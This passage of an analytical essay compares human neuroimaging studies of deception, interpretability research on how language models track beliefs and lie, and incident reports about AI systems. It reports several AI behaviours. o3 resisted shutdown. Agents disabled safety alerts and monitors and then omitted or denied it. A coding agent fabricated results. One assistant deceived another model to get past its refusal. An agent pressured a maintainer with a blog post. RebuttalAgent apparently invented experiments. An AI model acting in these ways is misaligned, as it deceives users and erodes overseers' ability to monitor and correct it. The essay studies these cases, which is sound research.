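Only the deception stories contained a false belief. The extra activity could therefore reflect a mismatch between what one character intends and what another expects, which is how Lissek and colleagues interpret some of it. The researcher faces a similar mismatch when an honest sentence in her paper gives the reviewer the wrong idea. The activity could also reflect feelings about unfairness, since the deceivers took advantage of their victims. Lissek and colleagues could have separated false belief from deception with a cartoon about an innocent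 misunderstanding, and deception from unfairness with one about a surprise party.

There were only two stories of each type, so a peculiarity of one story could also have affected the results. The medial prefrontal cortex was more active for simple deception than for stories in which two characters deceived a third, although both types had a victim with a false belief. The temporoparietal junction was most active for the stories with three characters, probably because there were more minds to follow. Some frontal areas were more active for cooperation than for deception, which doesn't fit the idea that only concealment needs extra processing.

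### People who deceive in the scanner

In *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*, Volz and colleagues scanned people while they deceived someone else. They distinguished simple deception, in which a player says something false, from sophisticated deception, in which a player tells the truth expecting not to be believed. The right temporoparietal junction was more active during both kinds of deception than when players told the truth without intending to deceive. *Neural mechanisms of deception in a social context*, a 2020 replication, found this increase on both sides of the brain but didn't reproduce all of the original results.

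A sophisticated deceiver says something true, so the extra activity can't come only from inventing a falsehood or holding back the truth. It may come from thinking about the listener, since a player who misleads with the truth has to foresee disbelief, while one who tells the plain truth and expects to be believed can give the listener little thought. But an honest researcher with a suspicious reviewer also has to foresee disbelief, and then overcome it. Both studies compared deceivers with people telling the plain truth, so they can't show whether such a researcher would use the region just as much. Players in the replication also took longer to respond when deceiving in either way, so some of the difference may reflect effort.

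Reviews that pool imaging studies of deception mostly find regions linked to effort. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* (Meier, Ray and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier review by Christ and others that found 13 peaks of activity related to deception, ten of them in regions associated with working memory, inhibitory control or switching between tasks. Activity in the inferior parietal lobule, next to the temporoparietal junction, did not fit this explanation.

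Lisofsky and colleagues followed up on that exception. They saw deception as social as well as effortful, so their review included more lifelike experiments in which people interacted. According to Meier and colleagues, Lisofsky's team found almost the same network as Christ, including the inferior parietal lobule. Meier and colleagues then pooled 45 studies and found seven clusters that were more active during deception. Two were in the supramarginal gyrus, a part of the same lobule that Meier's team considers important for the social side of deceiving.

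These reviews provide little evidence about anticipating detection. In at least 26 of the 45 studies, the experimenters told participants to lie, for example by faking memory loss or giving the wrong answer about a ring. Someone following such an instruction doesn't need to work out what the experimenter will notice. The 45 also include the cartoon study by Lissek and colleagues, in which nobody deceived anyone. The pooled results therefore mostly reflect people giving false answers on request, which requires inhibitory control but not much knowledge of what an observer can see.

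### Cooperating and competing with the same person

Tsoi, Dungan and colleagues (2016), in *Distinct neural patterns of social cognition for cooperation versus competition*, kept the partner and the task almost the same and changed only the players' interests. They scanned 18 people playing a game like rock, paper, scissors. Each player chose a circle or a square, trying either to match the other player's shape or to avoid matching it. In cooperative rounds, both players had the same goal and won a dollar each if they achieved it. In competitive rounds, their goals were opposed and only one could win. Participants thought they were playing with a person they had met, but their partner was a computer program.

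The four regions that Tsoi and colleagues examined for theory of mind were about equally active in both kinds of round. The left temporoparietal junction came closest to a significant difference (p = 0.051).

Tsoi and colleagues then looked at the pattern of activity within each region. They trained a program to tell cooperative from competitive rounds using five of the six scanner sessions, and tested it on the remaining one. It was right 52% to 54% of the time, depending on the region, which was better than chance (50%) in all four regions. In other rounds, where the computer decided the outcome and the players had nothing to choose, the program did no better than chance. This suggests the patterns depended on players thinking about each other, although the program's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of round in any region.

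The scores are close to 50% partly because the data are noisy, so the brain may distinguish a partner from a rival more clearly than they indicate. It could still use the same process for both. The thoughts "she will choose the circle to help me" and "she will choose the square to beat me" could produce different patterns just because their contents differ.

Players may also have revealed their intentions to a partner and hidden them from a rival. When cooperating, they tended to repeat their previous shape, perhaps to make themselves easier to predict. When competing, they followed no clear strategy. If they were revealing and hiding their intentions, stance and operation changed together, unlike in the 2021 sticker game, and the comparison measures *a + b + c*. The program was no more accurate for players who changed their strategy more, but a study of 18 people could easily miss such a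 link.

Other studies of cooperation and competition also find overlap, though their results differ on how strongly each engages theory-of-mind regions. *The neural bases of cooperation and competition* (2004) reports that both engaged a network of frontal and parietal regions that serves executive functions. In *Cooperative and Competitive Contextual Effects on Social Cognitive and Empathic Neural Responses*, theory-of-mind regions were more active when people helped another player in a game like Tetris than when they disrupted that player. People also played faster and more accurately when they helped, so they may have been more engaged in the game.

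*Neural implementation of computational mechanisms underlying the continuous trade-off* reports the most informative result. It used a game in which players could vary how competitive they were by degrees. The right temporoparietal junction registered social prediction errors, the differences between what a player expected the other to do and what the other did. Players then changed how competitively they played. A signal that follows a particular calculation is better evidence of a shared process than overlapping activity in the same brain region. But this calculation concerns what another person will do, and the researcher also needs to predict what the reviewer will notice.

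### How language models keep track of who knows what

Scientists can stop a language model partway through a task, change part of what it has computed, and see whether its answer changes, which they can rarely do with a person.

A language model divides text into short pieces called tokens. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers called activations, which dozens of layers update in turn. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

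*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied how language models keep track of what characters believe, using simple stories about two characters. Suppose Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. If neither can see what the other is doing, Bob doesn't know what is in the cup, so the right answer to a question about his belief is "unknown". If the story says that Bob can observe Carla, the answer is "coffee". The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 80 stories that it answered correctly. Other experiments used Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

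They mainly used activation swaps. They ran the model on the story above and asked what Carla believed was in the cup. They also ran it on a second story that mentioned Carla first and gave her tea. Then they copied the activations at the last token before the answer from the tea story into the coffee story and let the model continue.

Doing this after layer 56 changed the answer from coffee to tea in all 80 cases, so those activations held the answer itself. Doing it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to beer, which is wrong in both stories. At that stage the activations must have encoded something like "the drink mentioned first", which was tea in one story and beer in the other.

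To find the right drink, the model must connect it with the right character and container. It labels each of these by order of appearance, so Carla, the cup and coffee are the second character, container and drink. By layers 33 to 38, the token "coffee" carries the labels for Carla and the cup along with its own. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their labels reach the last token, and attention heads match them with the labels at "coffee". This match identifies the answer only as the second drink. Between layers 52 and 56, another match retrieves the word "coffee".

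Prakash and colleagues call each such match a lookback. It works like a cloakroom ticket, with one copy of the number on the coat and the other in the owner's pocket.

The model uses another lookback to work out what one character learns by watching the other. Prakash and colleagues began with stories in which Bob couldn't see Carla and swapped in activations from stories in which he could. If the swap worked, the answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink.

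| Where they swapped activations | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The sentences about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and the answer | After 31 |
| Both places at once | 10 onwards |

Up to layer 23, the visibility signal is in the sentences about who can see whom. After layer 31, its result is at the question and answer. Between layers 24 and 31, swapping only one of these two places failed because their signals no longer matched, while swapping both kept them matched. The lookup therefore seems to happen between those layers.

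The model tracks who can see whom in a distinct step, but that step is part of ordinary belief tracking. The stories involve no secrets or rivals, and the model needs the step just to work out what Bob knows. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that a model needs a separate mechanism for tracking what an observer can't see.

The main stories test a basic form of this skill. Each character fills only one container, so a character who can't see the other character is ignorant of what the other container holds rather than mistaken about it. The task therefore requires tracking what each character knows, but not understanding false beliefs. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears with stories from BigToM, another collection about beliefs.

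The stories also state who can see whom, while the researcher has to work out what will reach the reviewer. Prakash and colleagues couldn't determine what information the visibility lookup retrieves. Their evidence, from stories with only two characters, fits the idea that it retrieves the label of the character being observed, but a story with more characters would be a better test. Because the model only answered questions about other people's beliefs, these experiments can't show whether it uses the same steps when it decides what to tell someone or hide from them.

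### Internal signals of lying

Other studies have looked for the parts of a model that produce lies. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie in response to factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. In models of this kind, a few formatting tokens separate the user's question from the reply. At these tokens, the middle and late layers already favoured wrong answers such as Sydney and Melbourne, a pattern that resembles rehearsal.

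Huan and colleagues then set the output of individual parts of the model to zero and checked whether it still lied. The results suggest that the formatting tokens collect the subject of the question at around layer 10 and the instruction to lie at around layers 11 and 12. The token that starts the answer reads the result at around layer 13. The model did not use the formatting tokens in this way when it told the truth. Disabling 12 of its 1,024 attention heads reduced its rate of lying to no more than its ordinary error rate.

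This mechanism doesn't require a representation of what the listener already knows or would find suspicious. To name a wrong capital, the language model needs the question, the instruction and perhaps the right answer. The task resembles the one in the imaging studies where people gave false answers on request.

Huan and colleagues also found directions in the activations that distinguish white lies from malicious ones, and lies of omission from false statements. Adding or subtracting such a direction, a method called steering, changes what the model says. When the model responded to someone who had made a bad cake, steering it towards omission made it remark on the cake's "interesting flavor profile". This shows that the model represents some difference between omissions and false statements, but the difference could be in tone rather than in what the cook knows.

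Steering towards honesty raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%, even though the prompt told the model to lie. At the same strength, the steering lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 61.3% to 59.7%. Huan and colleagues suggest that lying may share some neurons with creative or hypothetical thinking. They didn't test whether the steered model became worse at anticipating objections.

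Models can also deceive without being told to lie. *The Point of No Return* (2026) studied five settings in which a model had an incentive to deceive, and looked for the point in its written reasoning where it became committed to deceiving. The study restarted the model from different points in the reasoning and counted how often the new continuations ended in deception. If 20 out of 100 continuations did so when restarted after one sentence, and 90 out of 100 did so after the next, the model would have become committed at the second of those sentences. Replacing the activations of fewer than 10% of the attention heads suppressed the commitment, including in settings not used to find those heads.

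Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, tried to predict deception before it happened. They gave Qwen3-14B tasks that it couldn't complete properly, for example because a tool was broken or a file was missing. The model could report the problem or cover it up, perhaps by making up the missing file. They trained a detector on activations from 1,500 attempts, using only the steps before the model did either.

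They then tested the detector on 500 other attempts, half of them deceptive. Given one deceptive and one honest attempt at random, it would rank the deceptive one as more suspicious about 89% of the time. It did as well without the last seven steps before the decision. With only the first step, it did no better than chance (51%), but with the first ten it reached 80%.

Li and colleagues also steered the attempts that the detector flagged. Of the 216 that would have ended in deception without steering, 121 became honest. Another 48 would have been honest without steering, and 13 of those became deceptive. Across all 500 attempts, the share of honest outcomes rose from 50% to 71.6%.

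Li and colleagues labelled each attempt by what the model did, so the detector may have learned something other than an intention to deceive. A model that keeps trying other approaches may have different activations from one that is about to report a failure, whether or not it has considered what the user will notice. Li and colleagues accept that the signals predict behaviour but aren't direct evidence of intent.

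Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives another reason not to infer too much from a model's answers. A model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so it can give a false answer even when it scores the true one higher. In one of Shkolnikov's experiments, about one in five answers was false in the cases where this procedure made a false answer possible. Li and colleagues removed the randomness, so it doesn't explain their results.

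Shkolnikov's main experiment comes closest to linking concealment with belief tracking. Two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, played a stock trader who had received a tip about a merger before it became public. A manager, Amy, then received an answer about whether the trader had known beforehand. Amy had already seen the tip in some versions of the prompt and knew only what the trader told her in others.

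Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Amy didn't already know than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher, even though neither answer brought any financial advantage. When the question was phrased positively, the differences were 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, but when it was phrased negatively, they were only 8 and 1.

What Amy knew therefore affected the models' preference for concealment. They may have used a representation of her knowledge to decide whether hiding the tip was worthwhile, as the researcher would with her reviewer. But the prompt stated what Amy knew, so "yes" may just have been a more natural answer after text saying she had seen the message. Shkolnikov measured how the models scored each answer, not which internal parts produced the score, so the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

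### An experiment that would test for overlap

None of these studies tested whether the parts of a model involved in deception overlap with those that track beliefs, and no other published study appears to have done so. Comparing layer numbers can't show whether they overlap, because the models differ in depth. Huan and colleagues found important steps for lying in layers 10 to 15 of a 32-layer model, and Prakash and colleagues found the visibility signal in layers 10 to 23 of an 80-layer model. Even within one model, parts in the same layer can do different things.

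A direct test would have one model use the same information both to inform someone and to keep that person uninformed. Suppose a company paid for the researcher's study, and the study dropped 12 people. The reviewer can see either the raw data, which show the exclusions, or the funding contract, but not both. The model has to mention only one of these facts in a note to him. It should mention the fact he can't see if its task is to inform him, and the one he already knows if its task is to keep him uninformed. Both tasks use the same story and the same two possible answers, and both depend on what the reviewer can see.

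Experimenters could first locate the visibility signal while the model informs the reviewer. They could then copy it into a run in which the model is hiding something and the reviewer has access to the other document. If concealment uses the same signal, the model should now mention the other fact. They could also look for attention heads that matter only for concealment, by disabling heads and testing the model on both tasks. The hypotheses predict different results:

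| Hypothesis | Visibility signal copied from informing to concealing | Disabling the heads most important for concealing |
|---|---|---|
| One capacity, two uses | The choice changes | Both tasks suffer |
| Shared core, extras for concealment | The choice changes | Some heads affect only concealing |
| Shared core, extras on both sides | The choice changes | Some heads affect only concealing, and others affect only informing |
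| Two separate capacities | The choice stays the same | Only concealing suffers |

With 80 stories for each task, the number Prakash and colleagues used, experimenters would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference if a swap worked 80% of the time in one task and 60% in the other. They would also have to check that the model did both tasks equally well before any swap. Otherwise, a swap could have less effect on concealment just because the model was already bad at it.

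The experiment would need a control task unrelated to minds, such as working out which of two disks holds a file. Tsoi and colleagues used a similar control in a brain scanner, comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. If the same signal also controlled the answer about the disks, it would be a general way of connecting things in a text rather than part of theory of mind. Disabling an equal number of randomly chosen attention heads would show whether any damage to the model has the same effect.

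The test should also cover all four combinations of stance and operation, so that experimenters can separate the effects *a*, *b* and *c*. Models may have learned to avoid deceiving people who object to it, so a signal that appears only in hostile concealment might reflect that reluctance rather than an ability needed to hide things.

Experimenters would be more likely to find parts that a model uses only for concealment if the reviewer could ask questions and request more documents. They would then have to compare those parts with the ones the model uses to answer equally difficult questions honestly.

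## AI systems that model reviewers and overseers

Until someone runs that experiment, we have to judge AI systems mostly by what they do. Some already do the honest half of the researcher's job. *Dancing in Chains* (He, Lyu and Fung, 2026) describes RebuttalAgent, a language model trained to answer reviewers of scientific papers.

### How RebuttalAgent answers a reviewer

RebuttalAgent handles one criticism at a time. Another language model first splits the review into separate comments, and a search program picks out the paragraphs of the paper most similar to the comment in question. RebuttalAgent receives the review, the comment and these paragraphs, and then works in three steps:

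1. It profiles the reviewer's overall stance (from accept to reject), attitude (for example constructive or dismissive), main concern and expertise. It also classifies the comment, for example as a complaint about a flawed evaluation, and rates its severity.
2. It chooses a strategy, which it writes as a numbered list of steps.
3. It writes the reply, using the paragraphs from the paper as evidence.

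He and colleagues started with over 200,000 comments that real authors had answered. For about 70,000 of these, larger models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 wrote a profile, a strategy and a new reply. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to imitate these examples. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs and training makes the highest-scoring ones more likely. The score was

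0.1 × format + 0.3 × analysis and strategy + 0.3 × reply + 0.3 × variety

A copy of the model from the end of the first stage supplied every part except the format score. It judged the reply on persuasiveness, clarity and correct use of evidence.

He and colleagues trained a separate model to rate replies as people would. On 6,000 new comments, it gave Qwen3-8B an average of 7.96 out of 10 before training and 9.42 afterwards, a gain of 18.3%. Three experienced reviewers rated replies to 100 comments and gave RebuttalAgent 9.57, compared with 9.26 for OpenAI's much larger o3. But when GPT-5 rated the replies, o3 scored 8.64 and RebuttalAgent 7.83. None of these raters had written the comments, so the ratings don't show whether the replies would have satisfied the people who did.

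A version trained on examples without the profile averaged 9.04, so the profile accounts for about a quarter of the improvement. In another version, He and colleagues stopped rewarding the quality of the analysis during reinforcement learning. The overall average fell to 9.23, but persuasiveness scores rose slightly in all four categories of comment. Having some picture of the reviewer apparently makes a reply more persuasive, but making that picture more accurate may not help further.

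### What the profile leaves out

The profile has no entry for what the reviewer cannot see. The closest entry is expertise, which records how well the reviewer knows the topic but not what the reviewer knows about this particular study. He and colleagues stress that authors and reviewers have different information, but they mean that authors don't know their reviewers' knowledge or biases. RebuttalAgent doesn't draw on private information either, because its evidence comes from a paper the reviewer can read.

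Suppose the researcher who dropped 12 participants used RebuttalAgent. It could correctly label her reviewer as a sceptical expert who worries about experimental rigour, without recording that he doesn't know about the dropped participants. The label would help her choose her tone and emphasis, but she couldn't infer from it that she needs to disclose the exclusions, or that she could get away with hiding them.

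A system can therefore score well at answering objections even if its observer model leaves out the observation channel. This gives some support to the idea that concealment needs more than answering objections does, but only for objections that a reviewer has already made. An honest author needs to know what her reader is missing when she tries to foresee objections, which RebuttalAgent never has to do.

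The missing entry also doesn't prove that RebuttalAgent can't track what a reviewer has seen. The experiments with Bob's bottle and Carla's cup showed that language models can track who has seen what without writing it down. Experimenters could test RebuttalAgent for this by giving it a document the reviewer hasn't read and checking whether it explains the contents or writes as if the reviewer already knew them.

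### Resolving a concern or quieting it

He and colleagues want an author to distinguish core criticisms, which need a direct answer, from minor points that "can be tactfully reframed". Reframing can be honest, as when a reviewer has misread a table and the researcher rightly responds by explaining it. But she could also treat the reviewer's question about the 12 missing participants as a complaint about how clearly she describes her sample, thank him, and promise a better description. The reviewer might be satisfied without learning whether the result depends on those participants.

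He and colleagues left out of the training data any comments that call for new experiments, because they didn't want the model to make up results. This is a sensible precaution, but it removes the cases in which honesty could do the most harm to a paper. A request to repeat the analysis with the 12 included would probably be one of these cases, because answering it takes new results as well as good wording, and those results may ruin the paper.

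The precaution also didn't fully work. In one example from He and colleagues, a reviewer asks how a paper defines its "canonical space" and whether the choice affects performance. RebuttalAgent replies that the authors have run additional experiments, and describes the results. RebuttalAgent cannot run experiments and had only the review, the comment and extracts from the paper, so it apparently invented the experiments. It also directs the reviewer to "Section X.Y". He and colleagues praise the reply for recognising that the reviewer really wanted experimental evidence.

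RebuttalAgent may well have correctly predicted what would satisfy this reviewer. The reviewer couldn't see that there had been no experiments, but nothing suggests that RebuttalAgent took this into account. Real authors often report new experiments in their replies, and RebuttalAgent may just have copied them.

In another example, a reviewer asks whether an algorithm has to start over when the user adds a certain kind of variable. The reply is yes from a version of RebuttalAgent trained without the reward for variety, and no from the final version. The replies can't both be right, but He and colleagues compare them only for style.

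We can define the difference between resolving a concern and quieting it by asking how strongly the reviewer suspects a problem. Let *p* be the probability he gives to it before the reply, *q* the probability he gives to it afterwards, and *t* the probability he would give to it if he had all the author's data. A reply resolves the concern, at least in part, if it brings him closer to *t*:

|*q* − *t*| < |*p* − *t*|

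A reply that lowers his suspicion while taking him further from *t* only quiets the concern. Here are three replies the researcher might send, with invented numbers:

| Reply | Suspicion before (*p*) | Suspicion after (*q*) | With all the data (*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a sound second analysis | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Reassures him about a result that depends on the exclusions | 50% | 10% | 90% |
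| Admits that the result depends on the exclusions | 50% | 90% | 90% |

If training rewards only the fall from *p* to *q*, the sound analysis and the empty reassurance get the same reward, and the honest admission gets the least. Scoring "correct use of evidence" as well helps a little, because a rater can notice when a reply contradicts the paper, but the rater can't tell whether an experiment outside the paper was run. Human judgements can have the same weakness. When He and colleagues chose good examples of real authors' replies to train their rating model, they looked for cases where the reviewer had later raised the paper's score. A reviewer may do that whether the author has resolved the concern or only reassured them.

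Experimenters could test whether a system resolves reviewers' concerns or only quiets them by giving it the same comment with two versions of the data, one in which the result holds and one in which it doesn't. A system that resolves concerns would write two very different replies, while one that quiets them might give the same reassurance both times.

They could then use the same check as for the researcher, by telling the system that the reviewer also has the raw data. A system that was anticipating detection would drop its false reassurance and mention the 12, while one that was merely careless with the truth would repeat it.

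### Persuading without a model of the listener

An AI system's success at persuasion is poor evidence that it understands the person it is persuading. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* with a game about three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target knows only five of the effects and initially prefers proposal C.

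The target will choose A if it learns two particular facts, but B if it learns everything. The persuader therefore has to reveal some facts and withhold others, much as the researcher has to decide what to put in her paper. Both decisions depend on what the target already knows and wants.

The persuader could see what the target knew and wanted in half the games, and had to find out by asking in the rest. The target was either a person or a simple program that answered questions truthfully but responded only to relevant facts. Some of the human targets played a role with assigned values, and others followed their own values. The table gives the share of games that people and o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, won as persuaders. A persuader who disclosed facts at random would win at most about 10% of games against the program.

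| Target | Persuader | Target's knowledge and wishes shown | Persuader has to find them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 22% | 29% |
| Program | o3 | 65% | 6% |
| People playing a role | People | 35% | 34% |
| People playing a role | o3 | 66% | 51% |
| People with their own values | People | 54% | 37% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 94% | 43% |

When o3 had to find out what the program knew, it asked fewer questions per game than people did (4.7 compared with 6.1) and disclosed more facts (5.3 compared with 2.5). Against people playing a role, it asked almost no questions but still won half its games. Moore and colleagues calculated that the facts it disclosed in those games would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time.

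The people o3 persuaded almost never made a worse choice than the program would have made. Some told o3 what they wanted to know without being asked. Others may have gone along with it when doing so left them no worse off. Many reviewers also say plainly what bothers them, so an AI system may be able to satisfy them without working out much about what they believe.

The figures for human targets are rough. Moore and colleagues excluded more than half of the games with people who followed their own values, mostly because the targets' first choices didn't match the values they had reported. The 94% comes from only 18 games.

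The 65% result against the program is more relevant to concealment. When given a description of the target, o3 usually chose the right mix of facts to reveal and withhold. It failed when it had to find out what the target knew and wanted, a weakness that would handicap an honest explainer as much as a deceiver. We would expect this if explaining and deceiving both draw on the same model of the observer. But Moore and colleagues point out that o3 may have failed for other reasons, such as difficulty planning over several steps or the program's limited replies. Developers who give an AI system a description of its reviewer may be doing the hardest part of the task for it, whether it uses the description to explain or to deceive.

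In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested o1-preview on an earlier version of the game and found a similar result. People did 11% better than the model when they had to infer what the target wanted, but the model did better than people when it already knew.

Newer models have caught up with people on at least some tasks that require predicting an opponent. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a game in which an employee decides each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The models and 67 people always played the employee, and the employer was a program that adapted to what the employee seemed to expect. GPT-5 earned 26.6 points per round, which was not significantly different from what people earned. In rock-paper-scissors,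 against opponents with three different depths of reasoning, GPT-5 adjusted its own depth and did better than people.

GPT-4.1 earned 18.5 points per round as the employee, but 27.8 when Sohail and colleagues asked it to predict the employer's choice before making its own. Anticipating the employer's inspections may not explain the whole gain, because the same request raised Gemini 2.0 Flash from 14.2 points to 22.4 even though its predictions were worse than chance. Groups that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so asking for a prediction may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive.

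The inspection game also leaves out much of what a concealer has to know. The employee in the game only has to predict when the employer will look, while the researcher also has to predict what her reviewer would notice and how he would interpret it.

### From staged tests to incident records

In 2025, most evidence that AI systems might deceive their overseers came from staged tests. Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* describes one by Palisade Research, a safety organisation, in which o3 interfered with its own shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow it. Later that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained models to reason about rules against scheming before they acted. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Tries to Train AI Not to Deceive Users* that covert actions became about 30 times rarer. But the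 models often realised they were being tested, and some of the improvement may have occurred because of this.

Since then, researchers have collected evidence from ordinary use. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) gathered 3.4 million posts from X that mentioned both AI and signs of trouble, and that included a picture or a link to a conversation. One language model removed the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. Another, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. After merging reports of the same event, the team had 698 incidents that scored at least 5, all from the five months to March 2026.

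Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, nearly five times as many. The number of posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold, so general interest in the subject doesn't fully explain the rise. More people were also using AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and people may have become better at documenting incidents.

Most of the evidence was modest. About three-quarters of the incidents got the lowest qualifying score, and only one got an 8. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also counted incidents as "scheming-related" if an agent acted against its user's wishes without hiding anything. The highest-scoring incident was of this kind. After the maintainer of a widely used software library rejected an agent's code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, possibly to pressure him.

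Other incidents come closer to the researcher's choice:

- A coding agent kept saying that it had fixed a fault when it hadn't, and made up results to match. It explained that it had done this "so you'd stop being angry".
- Another AI model refused a coding assistant's request. The assistant then repeated the request with a false but sympathetic reason, and the other model complied.
- Google's Gemini mentioned something that it knew from stored information about a user. When the user asked how it knew, its written reasoning planned to hide the source, and it claimed to have made a logical guess.

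The coding agent was quieting a concern. If its explanation was accurate, it had predicted its user's reaction, but it gave that explanation only after the event. The assistant worked out what would overcome an objection, which is what RebuttalAgent trains for, and used it to deceive. Gemini's answer is the best example of a cover story. The user would have expected a lucky guess from a model with no stored information, so Gemini seems to have used something like an innocent baseline. Even this example is uncertain, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

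Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that they often can't tell scheming from malfunction. An agent that reports saving a file it never saved may be lying, or it may have lost track of what it did. Their method also finds only incidents that somebody noticed. If an agent concealed something perfectly, its user would have had nothing to post, so we can learn little from the record about how well AI systems can conceal things.

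### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which one of its own agents, while doing routine engineering work inside the company, had weakened the monitoring meant to detect misbehaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) gives a full account.

A researcher told one agent not to post messages in the company's chat system. The agent first decided that this rule did not cover automatic safety alerts, then changed its mind and stopped the alerts. It truthfully told the researcher that it had sent no messages, but didn't mention the alerts. The other agent, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, removed a monitor while copying the design of another program. It reported that the work was done but didn't mention removing the monitor. When the user asked directly, it answered that it "did not remove an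 enabled monitor", according to The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*.

These reports closely resemble the researcher's paper that left out 12 participants, though similar behaviour can have different causes. Each says something true but leaves out something inconvenient, and Astra also gave a false answer when asked about the omission.

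OpenAI has suggested that the agents may have been too persistent, which it calls "benign" over-persistence in a quote in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). On this account, the agents treated monitoring as one more detail to settle while finishing the job, and stretched their instructions too far to do so. There is independent support for this. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and Palisade Research suspected in 2025 that training on maths and coding problems rewards models for getting round obstacles.

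Persistence doesn't explain Astra's false answer very well, because the work was already finished. Astra may have mistakenly believed that the monitor wasn't switched on, which would explain the odd word "enabled". Or it may have chosen that word to make the denial easier to defend. We can't tell which from the sentence alone.

Training can also produce concealment without any thought about an observer, as it did for the software agent Alice. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. Human judges rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping an object, and it learned instead to look as if it were grasping. Some weeds have come to resemble crops because farmers pulled up the ones that didn't.

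The same kind of selection could affect AI agents. Suppose a model cheats openly in 2% of its tasks and covertly in 1%, and that training removes 90% of the cheating that overseers notice and none of the rest. Open cheating falls to 0.2% of tasks, and covert cheating rises from a third of all cheating to 83%, although the model has learned nothing about its overseers. The figures are invented, but Kovařík and colleagues describe a real case in which a model penalised for deceptive reasoning learned to hide the signs and kept misbehaving.

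Some evidence suggests that Astra takes its observers into account. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Astra seems more likely to leave incriminating information out of its written reasoning when it suspects someone is watching.

Both agents in the October cases evidently knew about the monitoring, since they considered whether to keep it. But knowing about a monitor takes much less than predicting what its operators will notice. In the alerts case, the monitor kept recording its findings, and anyone who looked could have read them. An agent thinking hard about detection would have had reason to worry about that record. Astra didn't need much foresight to give its false answer either, because the user's question had already revealed what the user suspected.

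OpenAI does not yet have an explanation that satisfies it. According to Help Net Security, the company plans to compare agents in paired situations, rerun them from the same point to see how often they do the same thing, and examine their internal activations. It would be especially useful to test whether agents remove a monitor more readily than ordinary software that is just as much in the way, and whether they act differently when told that the user will see a complete record of the work.

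| Explanation | Does the agent remove monitors more readily than other obstacles? | Does it report more honestly when the user will see the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Over-persistence | No | No |
| A habit of avoiding monitors, learned in training | Yes | No |
| A model of the overseer, used to conceal | Yes | Yes |

The comparison of honest reporting would have to use a kind of record that the agent never saw in training. Otherwise, the agent might have learned to be honest whenever its instructions mention a record, without thinking about who would read it.

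OpenAI found that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misalignment as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, or some of its misbehaviour may have been harder to notice, and the number of flags doesn't show which. An agent may also recognise an artificial test and behave well because of it. Rerunning agents from the middle of a real job should reduce this problem, because everything they have seen up to then comes from ordinary work.
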